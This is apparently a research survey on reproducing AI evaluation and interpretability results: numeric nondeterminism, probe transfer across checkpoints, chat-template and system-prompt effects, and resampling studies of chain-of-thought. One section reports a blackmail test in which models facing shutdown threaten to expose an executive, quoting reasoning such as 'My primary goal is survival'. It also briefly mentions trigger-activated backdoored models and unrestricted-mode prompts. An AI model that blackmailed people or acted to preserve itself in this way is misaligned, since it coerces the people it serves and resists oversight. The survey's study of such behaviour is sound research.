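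A forward pass contains many sums, and the serving software splits them up differently depending on how many requests it processes together (the batch size), which can change the rounding. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests can affect the rounding in one's own. Horace He and others at Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main reason replies vary at temperature zero (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). They requested 1,000 completions of one prompt and got 80 different texts. After they replaced the relevant operations with versions that add in the same order for any batch size, all the completions were identical.

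LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports the same effect in SGLang, another serving program, on a smaller model, Qwen3 8B. Running one prompt 50 times at varying batch sizes produced three or four distinct outputs, and just one when the order was fixed. Fixing the order made the program about 34% slower on average, and SGLang's developers recommend it mainly for debugging and reproducing results. Their method also works above temperature zero, where a recorded seed makes the random draws repeatable.

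Rounding errors are tiny, so they change the text only when two tokens are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. After the first different token, the network is continuing a different text. Long chains of reasoning have many tokens at which two runs can diverge.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 settings in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation in bfloat16 was 1.04 points. A difference of a few points between two models on a small test of long reasoning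 may therefore be due to the hardware or batch size. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several sampled runs, or using 32-bit arithmetic when relying on a single run at temperature zero.

Changing the number format has a similar effect. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same weights on the same hardware in bfloat16 and in FP16, the other common 16-bit format. Depending on the model and benchmark, 49% to 100% of the replies differed. For Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics problems, 19% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Word-for-word agreement is a much stricter standard than most evaluations need, though. On a programming test, only about 26% of the same model's replies matched token for token, but 97.6% had the same outcome when the researchers executed the code.

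Du and colleagues restored much of the agreement between the two 16-bit formats by recomputing the final output step in 32 bits whenever the top two tokens were nearly tied. When they instead reduced every linear layer to an 8-bit format, the same step recovered only one percentage point, because the errors arose throughout the network. So an 8-bit copy differs more from the original than a copy converted from one 16-bit format to the other.

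The main danger in combining an evaluation with an internal measurement is regenerating the replies. Even at temperature zero, running the evaluation's prompts again may produce different replies, so the recorded activations may come from texts that nobody scored. It is safer to save the tokens from the evaluation and feed those back into the network. The activations will still contain rounding errors, but the errors can't grow by changing which token comes next. In Du and colleagues' analysis, the typical disturbance to a token's score was about 0.026, which would matter when two tokens are nearly tied but should hardly change a probe reading.

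### Whether a probe or autoencoder still works on another checkpoint

Suppose that an internal study used checkpoint A on inputs D, and an evaluation used checkpoint B, which encountered the inputs D_C. With M_A and M_B for the average internal measurement on each checkpoint, the gap between what the study measured and what the evaluation needs splits into two parts:

M_A(D) − M_B(D_C) = [ M_A(D) − M_B(D) ] + [ M_B(D) − M_B(D_C) ]

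The first bracketed term is the effect of changing the weights while keeping the inputs the same. Researchers can measure it by running both checkpoints on the same texts. The second is the input mismatch described in the previous section.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to separate harmful requests, such as "How can I kill a person?", from harmless ones with the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each base model: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained to imitate the output of DeepSeek-R1. The score was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher probe reading than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models and changed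 by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the successors.

The probes kept working even though the direction from harmless to harmful prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. Changes at right angles to a probe's direction don't affect its reading. If rotation alone caused the loss, a 30° turn would preserve cos 30°, or about 87%, of the separation between the two groups. On the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved. The angle between two checkpoints' directions is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

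The cut-off carried over less well. On a second set of prompts, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. The ranking of prompts carried over, but a given reading no longer meant the same thing. A claim that one prompt gets a higher reading than another therefore needs less checking than a claim about how many prompts exceed a threshold.

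The position in the input where the probe is applied also matters. In a second experiment, Laubrock trained probes on six model families to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text, then transferred them between the base and post-trained versions. The average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 at the tokens of the text itself. At the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, the loss was 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. A fall in d′ from 2 to 1 lowers AUC from about 0.92 to 0.76. Many of the probes at the text tokens already had the maximum score, which could hide some loss, but scores on the short chat messages had room to fall and fell little.

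These results fit with Tsatsos's, because those probes averaged the last eight tokens of a bare request with no chat template. The probes probably reveal more about how a network represents a request than about the state from which it answers. An internal study of the base model is more informative about that representation than about the answering state.

Further training can gradually make a probe less reliable. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the score of a probe fixed on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on coding tasks, while the score of a probe retrained at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. A monitor that is never retrained would therefore overstate the decline in readable information. Results during pretraining are mixed. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used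 probes to forecast a model's benchmark results from earlier checkpoints. One probe trained at step 200,000 still had an AUC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint, while a probe of a different design fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

Sparse autoencoders raise the same issue, because training one takes a lot of compute and researchers often borrow one from the base model instead. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) applies autoencoders from base Gemma 2 9B to the instruction-tuned version. A common check replaces a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much worse the network predicts text. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), an autoencoder from base Gemma 2 2B added 0.863 to the prediction error of the base model and 0.886 to that of the chat model. The test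 used ordinary web text, so it provides little evidence about chat conversations. By contrast, Tsatsos cites work by Kissane and colleagues on the first-generation Gemma 2B, in which the base autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features still mean the same thing. In *Feature Drift* (2026), Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues compared base and chat versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. According to Tsatsos's summary, base autoencoders reconstructed chat activations 7% to 8% worse, and the features stayed relevant but activated in different patterns. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), researchers repeatedly retrained Gemma. Reconstruction drifted more in deeper layers, but tests of individual features showed no consistent decline. Anyone who relies on a feature's name should recheck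 which passages activate it in the new checkpoint.

All of these transfers stay within one model family. Tsatsos also describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared and found an internal direction that detected it. The direction worked across models with different hidden goals if they shared a base model, but failed when the base models differed. Reusing a probe on an unrelated model is therefore much riskier than reusing it on a successor of the model it was built for.

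### What to record

For downloaded weights, a study should give the full checkpoint name, its revision or checksum, the download date, the number format, any quantisation, and the serving software, hardware and batch size. For a hosted model, it should give the provider, the exact version label, the run dates and the settings sent, and keep the raw replies, including errors. Saving each run's tokens is worthwhile in both cases because someone can measure activations on them later.

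Which mismatches are serious depends on the claim:

| Difference between the two studies | Claims that often survive | Claims that need a new measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Base and post-trained checkpoints | A property is readable from the tokens of a text | How the network uses the property to answer; how often it behaves in some way |
| Earlier and later snapshots | One input gets a higher probe reading than another, after a spot check | Readings against a fixed threshold; the meaning of named features |
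| Two 16-bit formats or batch sizes | Average scores on large tests; probe readings on saved text | Exact wording; small differences on short tests of long reasoning |
| Original and quantised copy | Few, until someone runs both on the same inputs | Scores and internal readings attributed to the original |
| Same open weights, different providers | The model can produce a certain output | Success rates; rankings of models |
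| Open-weight stand-in for a closed model | A language model can contain a certain mechanism | Any statement about the closed model's own mechanism |
| Product name with no version or date | The product once gave a certain reply | Any rate, and any link to an internal finding |

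## Matching the chat template and the system prompt

Two laboratories can load the same weights and still give the network different tokens for the same question. One may submit the bare question, while the other wraps it in the chat template and adds a system prompt before it. Both query the same function, but the replies and activations can differ greatly.

In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, "What does it feel like to be you?" With the chat template, Gemma replied that it was a large language model and had no feelings. Without the template, it described "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me".

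### The same question with and without the template

Maczan ran this comparison on eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 9 billion weights each. The base models received plain text. The instruction-tuned models received plain text in one condition and the chat template in another. Maczan used ten prompts that asked each model to describe itself, and collected ten replies to each prompt per condition. Claude Opus 4.8 marked whether each reply contained a disclaimer, such as "I'm just a language model", and whether it claimed some kind of experience, such as "I feel" or "I wonder". Its marks for disclaimers agreed almost perfectly with Maczan's on 87 replies.

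| Weights and input | Replies with a disclaimer | Replies claiming experience |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Instruction-tuned, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Instruction-tuned, chat template | 53% | 1% |

In all eight instruction-tuned models, the template raised the rate of disclaimers and lowered the rate of claims of experience. When the base and instruction-tuned models both received plain text, post-training nearly tripled the rate of claims of experience from 5.5%, and adding the template then lowered it to 1%. A reader who compared only the top and bottom rows of the table could wrongly conclude that post-training suppresses these claims. The base models never received the template, so the study can't show whether its markers would have affected them too. The averages also come from only ten handwritten prompts.

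This is relevant to the distress results for Gemma 3, because Soligo and colleagues counted openly emotional language. Their conversations used the chat template, and a plain-text test of the same checkpoint could produce quite a different rate.

The template can also narrow what a model writes about. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 14 models the prompt "Write a metaphor about time." and sampled 50 replies from each at temperature 1. With the template, most replies compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, replies also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow, and they are more widely scattered in the paper's plot. Kwon and Zou give no diversity score, so the size of the effect is unclear, and this experiment used only one prompt.

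The chat template also affects accuracy. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) studied whether networks answer more mathematics questions correctly when they skip or repeat some of their layers. To decide on an input format, they gave 200 questions to each of six models with and without the template. The wording was the same in both cases, asking for only the final answer, in a box, and including one worked example ("What is 1+1?").

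| Model | Accuracy, plain text | Accuracy, chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0% | 1.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 20.5% | 2.5% |

All six models did worse with the chat template, so Westerhoff and colleagues left it out of their experiments. But Qwen3-8B did worse by only one question, and Qwen2.5-3B by four. For the two Qwen2.5 models and Qwen1.5-MoE, the templated version also added a system message, so their results reflect both the template and the system message.

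The larger drops do not show that templates make models worse at mathematics, because Westerhoff and colleagues stopped every reply after 50 tokens and marked it wrong if it had not reached a boxed answer. Post-training teaches many models to explain their working in a chat, so the template probably pushed many answers past the limit. When the template was used with different wording, and with the worked example presented as an earlier exchange between user and model, Qwen3-32B scored 51.4% on a larger set of 10,000 questions, compared with 34.8% with the plain-text prompt. Even without the template, raising the limit from 50 to 1,024 tokens increased Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the hardest questions from 5.6% to 37.0%. The measured effect of a template therefore depends on the wording and the length limit used with it.

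### Reproducing the template's effect from inside

Maczan also looked for the disclaimers in the activations of three of the models. For each model, Maczan averaged the middle-layer activations where the model was disclaiming and subtracted the average where it was not, which gave a direction. Adding twice this direction at every generated token, without the template, raised the disclaimer rate at least as much as the template alone did. The rate rose from 28% to 50% in Qwen 2.5 7B (40% with the template alone), from 33% to 53% in Llama 3.1 8B (52%), and from 52% to 75% in Gemma 2 9B (75%).

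Maczan concludes that applying the template acts inside the network like adding a fixed vector. That is plausible for disclaimers, but equal rates can have different causes. The template changes the input tokens, whereas the vector acts at one layer while the model is writing. If the template worked entirely through the vector's direction, subtracting the vector with the template in place should return the disclaimer rate to its plain-text level. Subtracting it lowered Llama's rate to 25%, below its plain-text rate of 33%, and Gemma's only to 65%, well above its plain-text rate of 52%. Qwen's rate fell to 30%, close to its plain-text rate, but this is hard to interpret because adding a random vector of the same length lowered Qwen's rate by 25 percentage points, though it had little effect on the other two models.

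The disclaimer direction also seems to account for only one of the template's two effects. Claims of experience had their own, largely different direction (the cosine between the two was 0.17 to 0.44, where 1 means identical). Steering the models away from disclaimers left claims of experience mostly unchanged. A study of the models' internals that found the disclaimer direction would therefore have explained only part of what the template does, and only for these models at one layer.

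### How many layers a system prompt changes

Attention can carry information from a system prompt to every later position in the sequence. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how many layers a system prompt affects. They ran 100 general questions on 17 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, using each model's official template, with each of 20 system prompts and with no system prompt. The prompts came in five groups of four: minimal ("You are a helpful assistant."), persona ("You are a grumpy old man who hates technology."), safety, format (such as answering only in bullet points) and domain (such as being a cardiologist).

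Their measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. It compares how a layer arranges the tokens relative to one another, rather than comparing the activations number by number. For one question and one layer, let X be a table of the activations without a system prompt, with a row for each token and a column for each number in the residual stream. Let Y be the same table with the system prompt. The first step is to subtract each column's average from that column, in both tables. Then

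CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖ )

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. There is an equivalent calculation that is easier to picture. For each table, take the product of every token's row with every other token's row, which gives a grid of how similar each pair of tokens is. CKA is the cosine between the two grids when each is written out as one long list. It equals 1 if the grids are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common.

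Suppose a question has three tokens and the layer has one number per token. Without the system prompt, the numbers are 1, 2 and 3, and subtracting their average leaves −1, 0 and 1. If the system prompt changes the numbers to 1, 3 and 2, subtracting the average leaves −1, 1 and 0, and CKA is 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25. If the system prompt instead changes them to 11, 12 and 13, subtracting the average leaves −1, 0 and 1 again, so CKA is 1 even though every activation has risen by 10.

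Usama and Chang averaged CKA over the 100 questions and counted a layer as changed if the average was below 0.95. Comparisons under an identical prompt averaged 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The cut-off is therefore about 16 standard deviations below the level expected from noise (the paper's figure of 300 appears to be a mistake). They do not specify how they matched tokens when a system prompt makes the sequence longer, which anyone repeating the measurement would need to know.

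Across the 14 models with up to 14 billion weights, persona prompts changed 50.3% of layers on average, format prompts 44.5%, domain prompts 26.2%, safety prompts 7.3% and minimal prompts 4.9%. Prompt length did not explain this order, since safety prompts were slightly longer than persona prompts. Among persona prompts, asking the model to act as a Shakespearean actor changed 61.2% of layers, and asking it to act as a kindergarten teacher changed 36.2%. The contrast between persona and safety prompts was as large in the biggest models. In Llama 3.1 70B, persona prompts changed 81.5% of layers and safety prompts 9.1%.

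The changed layers formed continuous bands whose position depended on the model. CKA dropped most steeply within the first 6% of the network's depth in Mistral 7B, and within the last 6% in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. A persona prompt may therefore affect a probe at a fixed relative depth in one model but hardly affect it in another.

To test whether the changed layers influence the output, Usama and Chang gave each model ten programming requests under the system prompts. They replaced the activations at the five most changed layers with those from the run without a system prompt, and did the same at the five least changed layers. In 16 of the 17 models, replacing the most changed layers had a larger effect on the share of output lines that looked like code. This is good evidence that CKA finds layers that matter for format, but little evidence about safety prompts, which are meant to affect refusals.

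### What the similarity measure can miss

Usama and Chang conclude from the low figure for safety prompts that models take in a safety instruction without acting on it deeply, which would help explain why users can so often get around one. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about personas, because CKA cannot detect a vector that a system prompt adds equally to every token, as the example with 11, 12 and 13 shows. Usama and Chang cite work by Arditi and colleagues which found that refusal depends on a single direction in the activations. A safety prompt could move every token by the same amount along that direction without lowering CKA.

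CKA also responds weakly to small changes. Usama and Chang prove that the drop in CKA grows with the square of the change in the centred activations when that change is small. If one prompt's change to the activations lowers CKA to 0.90, a change of the same shape and half the size lowers it only to about 0.975. Only the first counts as a changed layer. The difference between 50% and 7% of layers may therefore overstate how much more a persona prompt changes the activations.

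Usama and Chang also found that safety prompts leave a trace in the activations. They trained a classifier at each layer to identify the group a system prompt came from, using the difference between the activations with and without the prompt. In the 14 smaller models, the classifiers were right 97.8% of the time on average and at least 85% of the time at every layer, compared with 21% by chance. Usama and Chang conclude that the information is present but unused, but the classifiers could equally be detecting the kind of shift that CKA ignores. The choice of questions matters too, because an instruction to refuse requests about hacking is barely relevant when the user asks an ordinary factual question.

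One of the four "safety" prompts tells the model that it has no restrictions. Its CKA values across layers had a correlation of 0.997 with those of the three restrictive prompts. Usama and Chang describe the two kinds of instruction as computationally indistinguishable at this level. But CKA measures only how much a layer changed, so two prompts that pushed the activations in opposite directions could give the same values.

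### Shifts and rearrangements

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, studied how a prompt changes a model's activations. They showed a model the same texts under two instructions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?", and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt. They then looked for a single rule that would convert the activations under the first instruction into those under the second for every text.

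Cheng and Kriegeskorte tried five kinds of rule, each more flexible than the one before. The first is a shift, which adds the same vector b to every activation x. The second also rotates or reflects the activations and scales them all by one factor. The third allows a different scaling along each rotated axis. The fourth is an affine map, b + (x − a)M, where a is a reference point and the matrix M can mix the coordinates in any linear way. The fifth is a small neural network. They fitted each rule on some of the texts and tested it on the rest, using three language models. They did the same with pictures for three models that also process images.

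The shift accounted for the largest share of the change, especially in early layers. But a rule can account for most of the change in activations without reproducing its effect on the answers, so they also ran the model with the first instruction, replaced the last token's activations at one layer with the converted version, and let the model write its answer. The shift alone moved the answers substantially towards the second instruction's task, and each more flexible rule moved them further. Only the affine map and the rules more flexible than it brought the texts close to the arrangement that the second instruction produces, with texts expressing the same emotion grouped together.

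These were task instructions, not system prompts. The shift is also shared by many texts at one position, whereas CKA ignores a shift shared by all positions in one text. The results therefore do not show what safety prompts do, but they do show that a change can preserve every distance between activations and still alter what a model writes, so a CKA near 1 does not prove that a prompt had no effect.

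The distinction also helps predict how a format change will affect a probe. A linear probe's reading is w · x, where w is the probe's direction and x is the input's activation vector. If the template adds the same vector b to every input's activations, the reading becomes w · x + w · b, so every reading shifts by the same amount. Suppose a probe flags readings above 5, and two requests score 4 and 6 on plain text. If the template adds 2 to each reading, the scores become 6 and 8, so the probe flags both requests even though their order is unchanged. If the template also mixes coordinates, the order can change too.

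A researcher can tell which case applies by running the same few dozen questions in both formats and subtracting one format's probe readings from the other's. If the differences are nearly constant, a new cut-off is enough. If they vary a lot from question to question, the probe needs new training data in the deployed format.

### Choosing between raw text and the deployed format

Raw text suits questions about what pretraining produced, as in Hollowell's work on emotion vectors. It also allows a fair comparison of base and instruction-tuned weights, because both can receive the same tokens, and it can reveal outputs that the template makes rare. In their main study, Kwon and Zou gave 16 models short openings such as "Actually," without a template and collected 256,000 continuations. With the template, openings like these often led to a brief request for clarification. Without it, the models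 wrote about subjects ranging from algebra to religion, and the most common subjects differed between model families.

Such output is a poor guide to ability or ordinary use. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of its samples, yet Kwon and Zou note that it does not necessarily do worse than other models on legal benchmarks. Raw text can also put an instruction-tuned model in conditions it wasn't trained for. About 6.8% of the samples broke down into repetition, with rates ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models.

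An instruction-tuned model still differs from its base model when the template is removed. Over a quarter of Qwen's repetitive samples contained polite phrases such as "let me know". Maczan found that instruction-tuned models' average activations on plain text lay 38% of the way from the base model's average to the average under the template. Running an instruction-tuned model on plain text is therefore a separate condition, which few users encounter.

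Researchers need the deployed format to make claims about what users encounter, including refusals, descriptions of the model's own nature and expressions of distress. Its main drawback is that it complicates comparisons between model families. Each family has its own markers, so a difference in activations may come partly from the markers. Usama and Chang list this among the limitations of their comparisons between models.

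An internal measurement meant to explain an evaluation score should use the evaluation's exact input, including the system prompt. A second run on plain text can help separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the format. Westerhoff and colleagues reasonably omitted the template because they wanted to study the order of layers without interference from formatting failures. Their findings about layers therefore apply to plain-text questions with 50-token answers, and would need retesting before anyone used them to explain a chatbot's mathematics score.

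### How a mismatch shows itself

A mismatch in the chat template or system prompt often first shows up as a score that differs from the published one. Westerhoff and colleagues re-examined a system by Li and colleagues, whose evaluation code applies a template to the Qwen models. When Westerhoff's team applied the template, all three Qwen models scored below the published figures at every difficulty level. Without it, two of the models matched the published figures at some levels and the third matched them at none, so the template was probably not the only difference.

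The replies can be more informative than the score. Li and colleagues' prompt asked for the answer in a box and used the word ANSWER as a placeholder, and Qwen3-8B put that word in the box in 43.8% of its replies. Other models ran out of tokens while still writing out their reasoning. Replies that continue the user's question instead of answering it, or that carry on into an invented next turn, are also signs of a wrong format.

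This formatting problem had also been mistaken for a finding about the network's layers. Li and colleagues trained a small second network to choose which layers to skip or repeat for each question, and reported that it improved accuracy. When Westerhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original prompt, accuracy improved only for the two models whose answer format the prompt had broken. The improvement disappeared after they added the worked example, which fixed the format, so altering the layers had mostly helped the models put an answer in the box.

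Researchers can compare the exact tokens that each study sends to the network for one question, including special markers. This requires no forward pass. It will reveal a missing marker for the start of the model's turn, a second opening marker (if both the template and the tokenizer add one), or a default system prompt that some templates insert when the researcher supplies none. If the tokens differ for a good reason, the next step is to run a few dozen questions in both formats and read the replies. That is enough to notice a drop like Qwen3-32B's from 40% to 1%, though even 200 questions are too few to tell whether a difference of half a point is real.

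With a hosted model, the researcher usually cannot see the final token list, but many providers report how many input tokens they charged for. If the model is open-weight, the researcher can apply the published template locally, count the tokens and compare the two counts. If the provider's count is consistently 30 tokens higher, that suggests the provider is adding text of its own.

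## Matching single forward passes with sampled text

Two studies can run the same weights on the same input tokens and still get results that are hard to compare, because one scores sampled text and the other measures a single forward pass.

Suppose that at one point in a run only two tokens are plausible, with scores of 2 and 1, and the run can succeed only if the program picks the higher-scoring one. By the sampling formula, the program picks it 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% of the time at temperature 0.5, and always under greedy decoding. If the run needs ten such choices, and they are independent, it succeeds 4.4%, 28% and 100% of the time, respectively. Temperature doesn't change the activations on a fixed text, so a researcher who recorded them at the first choice would get the same result in all three cases, while an evaluator could measure a success rate anywhere from 4.4%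 to 100%, depending on the decoding settings.

Temperature also affects how much an internal change alters the success rate. Suppose steering widens the gap between the two scores from 1 to 1.5 at every choice. The success rate rises from 4.4% to 13% at temperature 1 and from 28% to 62% at temperature 0.5, but it stays at 100% under greedy decoding. An evaluator who used only greedy decoding would conclude that the steering did nothing.

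In real text the choices are not independent. An early slip can lead to more mistakes, or the network may correct it later. Multiplying probabilities from one pass therefore doesn't give the success rate, so researchers estimate it by sampling.

### Regenerating a text from a chosen sentence

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much each sentence in a chain of thought affects the final answer. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B at temperature 0.6, running it ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems. They chose ten problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time, so that there was variation to explain, and kept one correct and one incorrect response for each of these. The 20 responses averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

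To test a sentence, they cut the response just before it and had the model write the rest 100 times, each time beginning with a newly sampled sentence. They also generated 100 continuations with the original sentence left in place. Some of the new sentences meant much the same as the original, so they used a second network to compare meanings and set those runs aside. They then compared the final answers in the two groups:

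importance = Σ_a p(a) × log( p(a) / q(a) )

Here p(a) is the share of runs that ended in answer a after a different sentence, and q(a) is the share after the original one. The sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q, which is 0 when the two sets of shares are the same. If 90% of runs are correct with the original sentence and 50% with a different one, and there is only one wrong answer, the importance is 0.51.

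One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and each of the other four digits takes four binary digits. In the correct response, the model first pursued 20, the result of counting four binary digits for all five, and the share of continuations that reached 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. The share jumped at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal first.

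Earlier researchers often cut the text off and forced the model to answer immediately. This misses the effect of sentence 13, because the model has not yet done the calculation that the sentence proposes. Calculations appeared to matter most when Bogdan's team forced answers, but plans and expressions of doubt mattered more when the team resampled.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) still uses forced answers. Its measure cuts the reasoning after each token, forces an answer, and averages the gap between the answer's probability at that point and its probability after the full text. This is a sensible way to find out what the network can already answer at each point, but it does not show what answer the run would have reached if it had continued.

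### Self-preservation in a blackmail test

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used resampling to check whether a model's written reason for an action influences what it does. In their scenario, taken from earlier work by Lynch and colleagues, the model plays an email assistant called Alex. It reads that the company will wipe it at 5 pm and that Kyle, the executive responsible, is having an affair. In some runs the model threatens to expose him, and its reasoning may include sentences such as "My primary goal is survival."

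For each of four models, Macar and colleagues collected 20 reasoning texts that led to blackmail. They generated 100 continuations for each sentence at temperature 0.7, and another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Replacing a sentence once may have little effect, because the model can write the same idea a few lines later. The researchers therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stopped coming back, and counted how many attempts this took. They then calculated importance from only the continuations where the idea never returned.

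Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, fewer than for any other category. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points for a choice between two outcomes near 50%. Sentences in which the model formed a plan had a larger effect. The finding depends on the step that excluded returning ideas, because all the categories looked about equally important without it.

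Macar and colleagues think the sentences about survival are closer to after-the-fact justifications than to causes. The experiment supports this for the sentences themselves, but it provides less evidence about whether the threat of being wiped matters. The emails announcing the threat were still in the prompt for every continuation, and the network could respond to them without writing anything about survival. The researchers call the result a null finding and caution that internal representations may not match the text. One could test the effect of the threat by removing those emails from the prompt or by intervening on activations that represent it.

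### Pasted sentences and sampled sentences

Macar and colleagues also tried to steer the models away from blackmail by adding sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model's reasoning in other runs. Most of these insertions hardly changed the blackmail rate. The researchers then sampled many next sentences from the model at the same point and kept the ones with the intended meaning. Inserting these had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail.

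Two runs with the same text so far are in the same state, so the runs in which the model expressed doubt were not already more likely to avoid blackmail. Any later difference in outcome rates must come from the sampled sentence. A more serious concern is that a sentence sampled in context may convey more than a stock phrase such as "But I'm not sure", in which case some of the difference is due to content. Handwritten and sampled sentences also differed less in their immediate effects than in their final ones. In the blackmail scenario, 65% of handwritten sentences and 67% of sampled ones changed the plan in the text immediately after them, although 25% of the handwritten ones had no visible effect, compared with 11% of the sampled ones.

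So pasting in a sentence and seeing no change is weak evidence that the idea has no influence on a model. The same caution applies to interpretability studies that record activations on handwritten reasoning.

In another experiment, the team moved reasoning from one prompt to another. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then placed the first few sentences of its reasoning after the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had biased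 many small choices in the reasoning, including how often the model reconsidered. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

This makes a forward pass at the end of a response harder to interpret. A researcher who measured only the pass that produces the answer might find that it depends on the preceding reasoning, but miss that the hint had shaped that reasoning.

### What a single text can establish

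Macar and colleagues argue that a single chain of thought is a fundamentally inadequate basis for interpreting a reasoning model. This is true for claims about how often a model does something, or why it usually does it, because you can't tell from one text how many others would have ended differently.

For some other claims, a single text is enough. If a probe can decode the hinted answer from the activations at a certain sentence, that result holds whatever the other texts contain. If patching those activations changes the next-token scores, the activations have a causal effect on the network's output for that input. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) deliberately limit *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to such a case. They divide one reasoning text into units and estimate how much each unit contributes to the probability of the output that follows. They sample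 no new text, and the number of forward passes grows linearly with the number of units. Across five datasets and four reasoning models, their attributions matched the models' behaviour better than those of alternative methods. The result explains why this output was likely after this reasoning, but does not show what the model would have written instead.

*Thought Anchors* directly compares the two approaches. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed, which requires only forward passes on the existing text. They compared these changes with the effects of one sentence on another estimated by resampling. The two measures correlated positively in 19 of the 20 responses, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking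 attention isolates direct effects while resampling includes indirect ones, and the resampled values are noisy. Still, a correlation of 0.20 is too low for a researcher to identify which sentences changed the outcome from forward passes alone.

Holding the text fixed also removes the random differences between sampled replies. Im, Oldfield and colleagues used this method to trace the influence of a user's opinion in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026). They asked two models whether a story's author was in the wrong, with and without the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B-it and from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The models seldom acknowledged the suggestion. A keyword search followed by manual inspection found explicit mentions in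 4 of 500 Gemma responses and 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses, though the search may have missed some.

Im and colleagues ran the same response through the network under both prompts and compared the next-token probabilities at every position. They then trained a small network to edit the activations at a middle layer so that one prompt produced the other's probabilities. The closing question, line breaks, indentation and punctuation contributed more than the words that made the argument.

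They tested this on the unmodified models by copying activations at those positions from one run to the other. This removed 16.2% of the difference between the two prompts' predictions in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. The patches did about 2 to 8 times better than patches at randomly chosen positions. The chosen positions carry some of the suggestion's influence, but more than 80% of the difference remained. The method also holds the preceding text fixed and measures the effect on one token at a time, whereas in a real run a changed word would affect everything after it.

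It is nevertheless possible to connect these small differences to behaviour. Suppose one samples responses under prompt A and adds up, over all positions t, the divergence D between the next-token probabilities under prompts A and B:

K = E[ Σ_t D( p_A,t ‖ p_B,t ) ]

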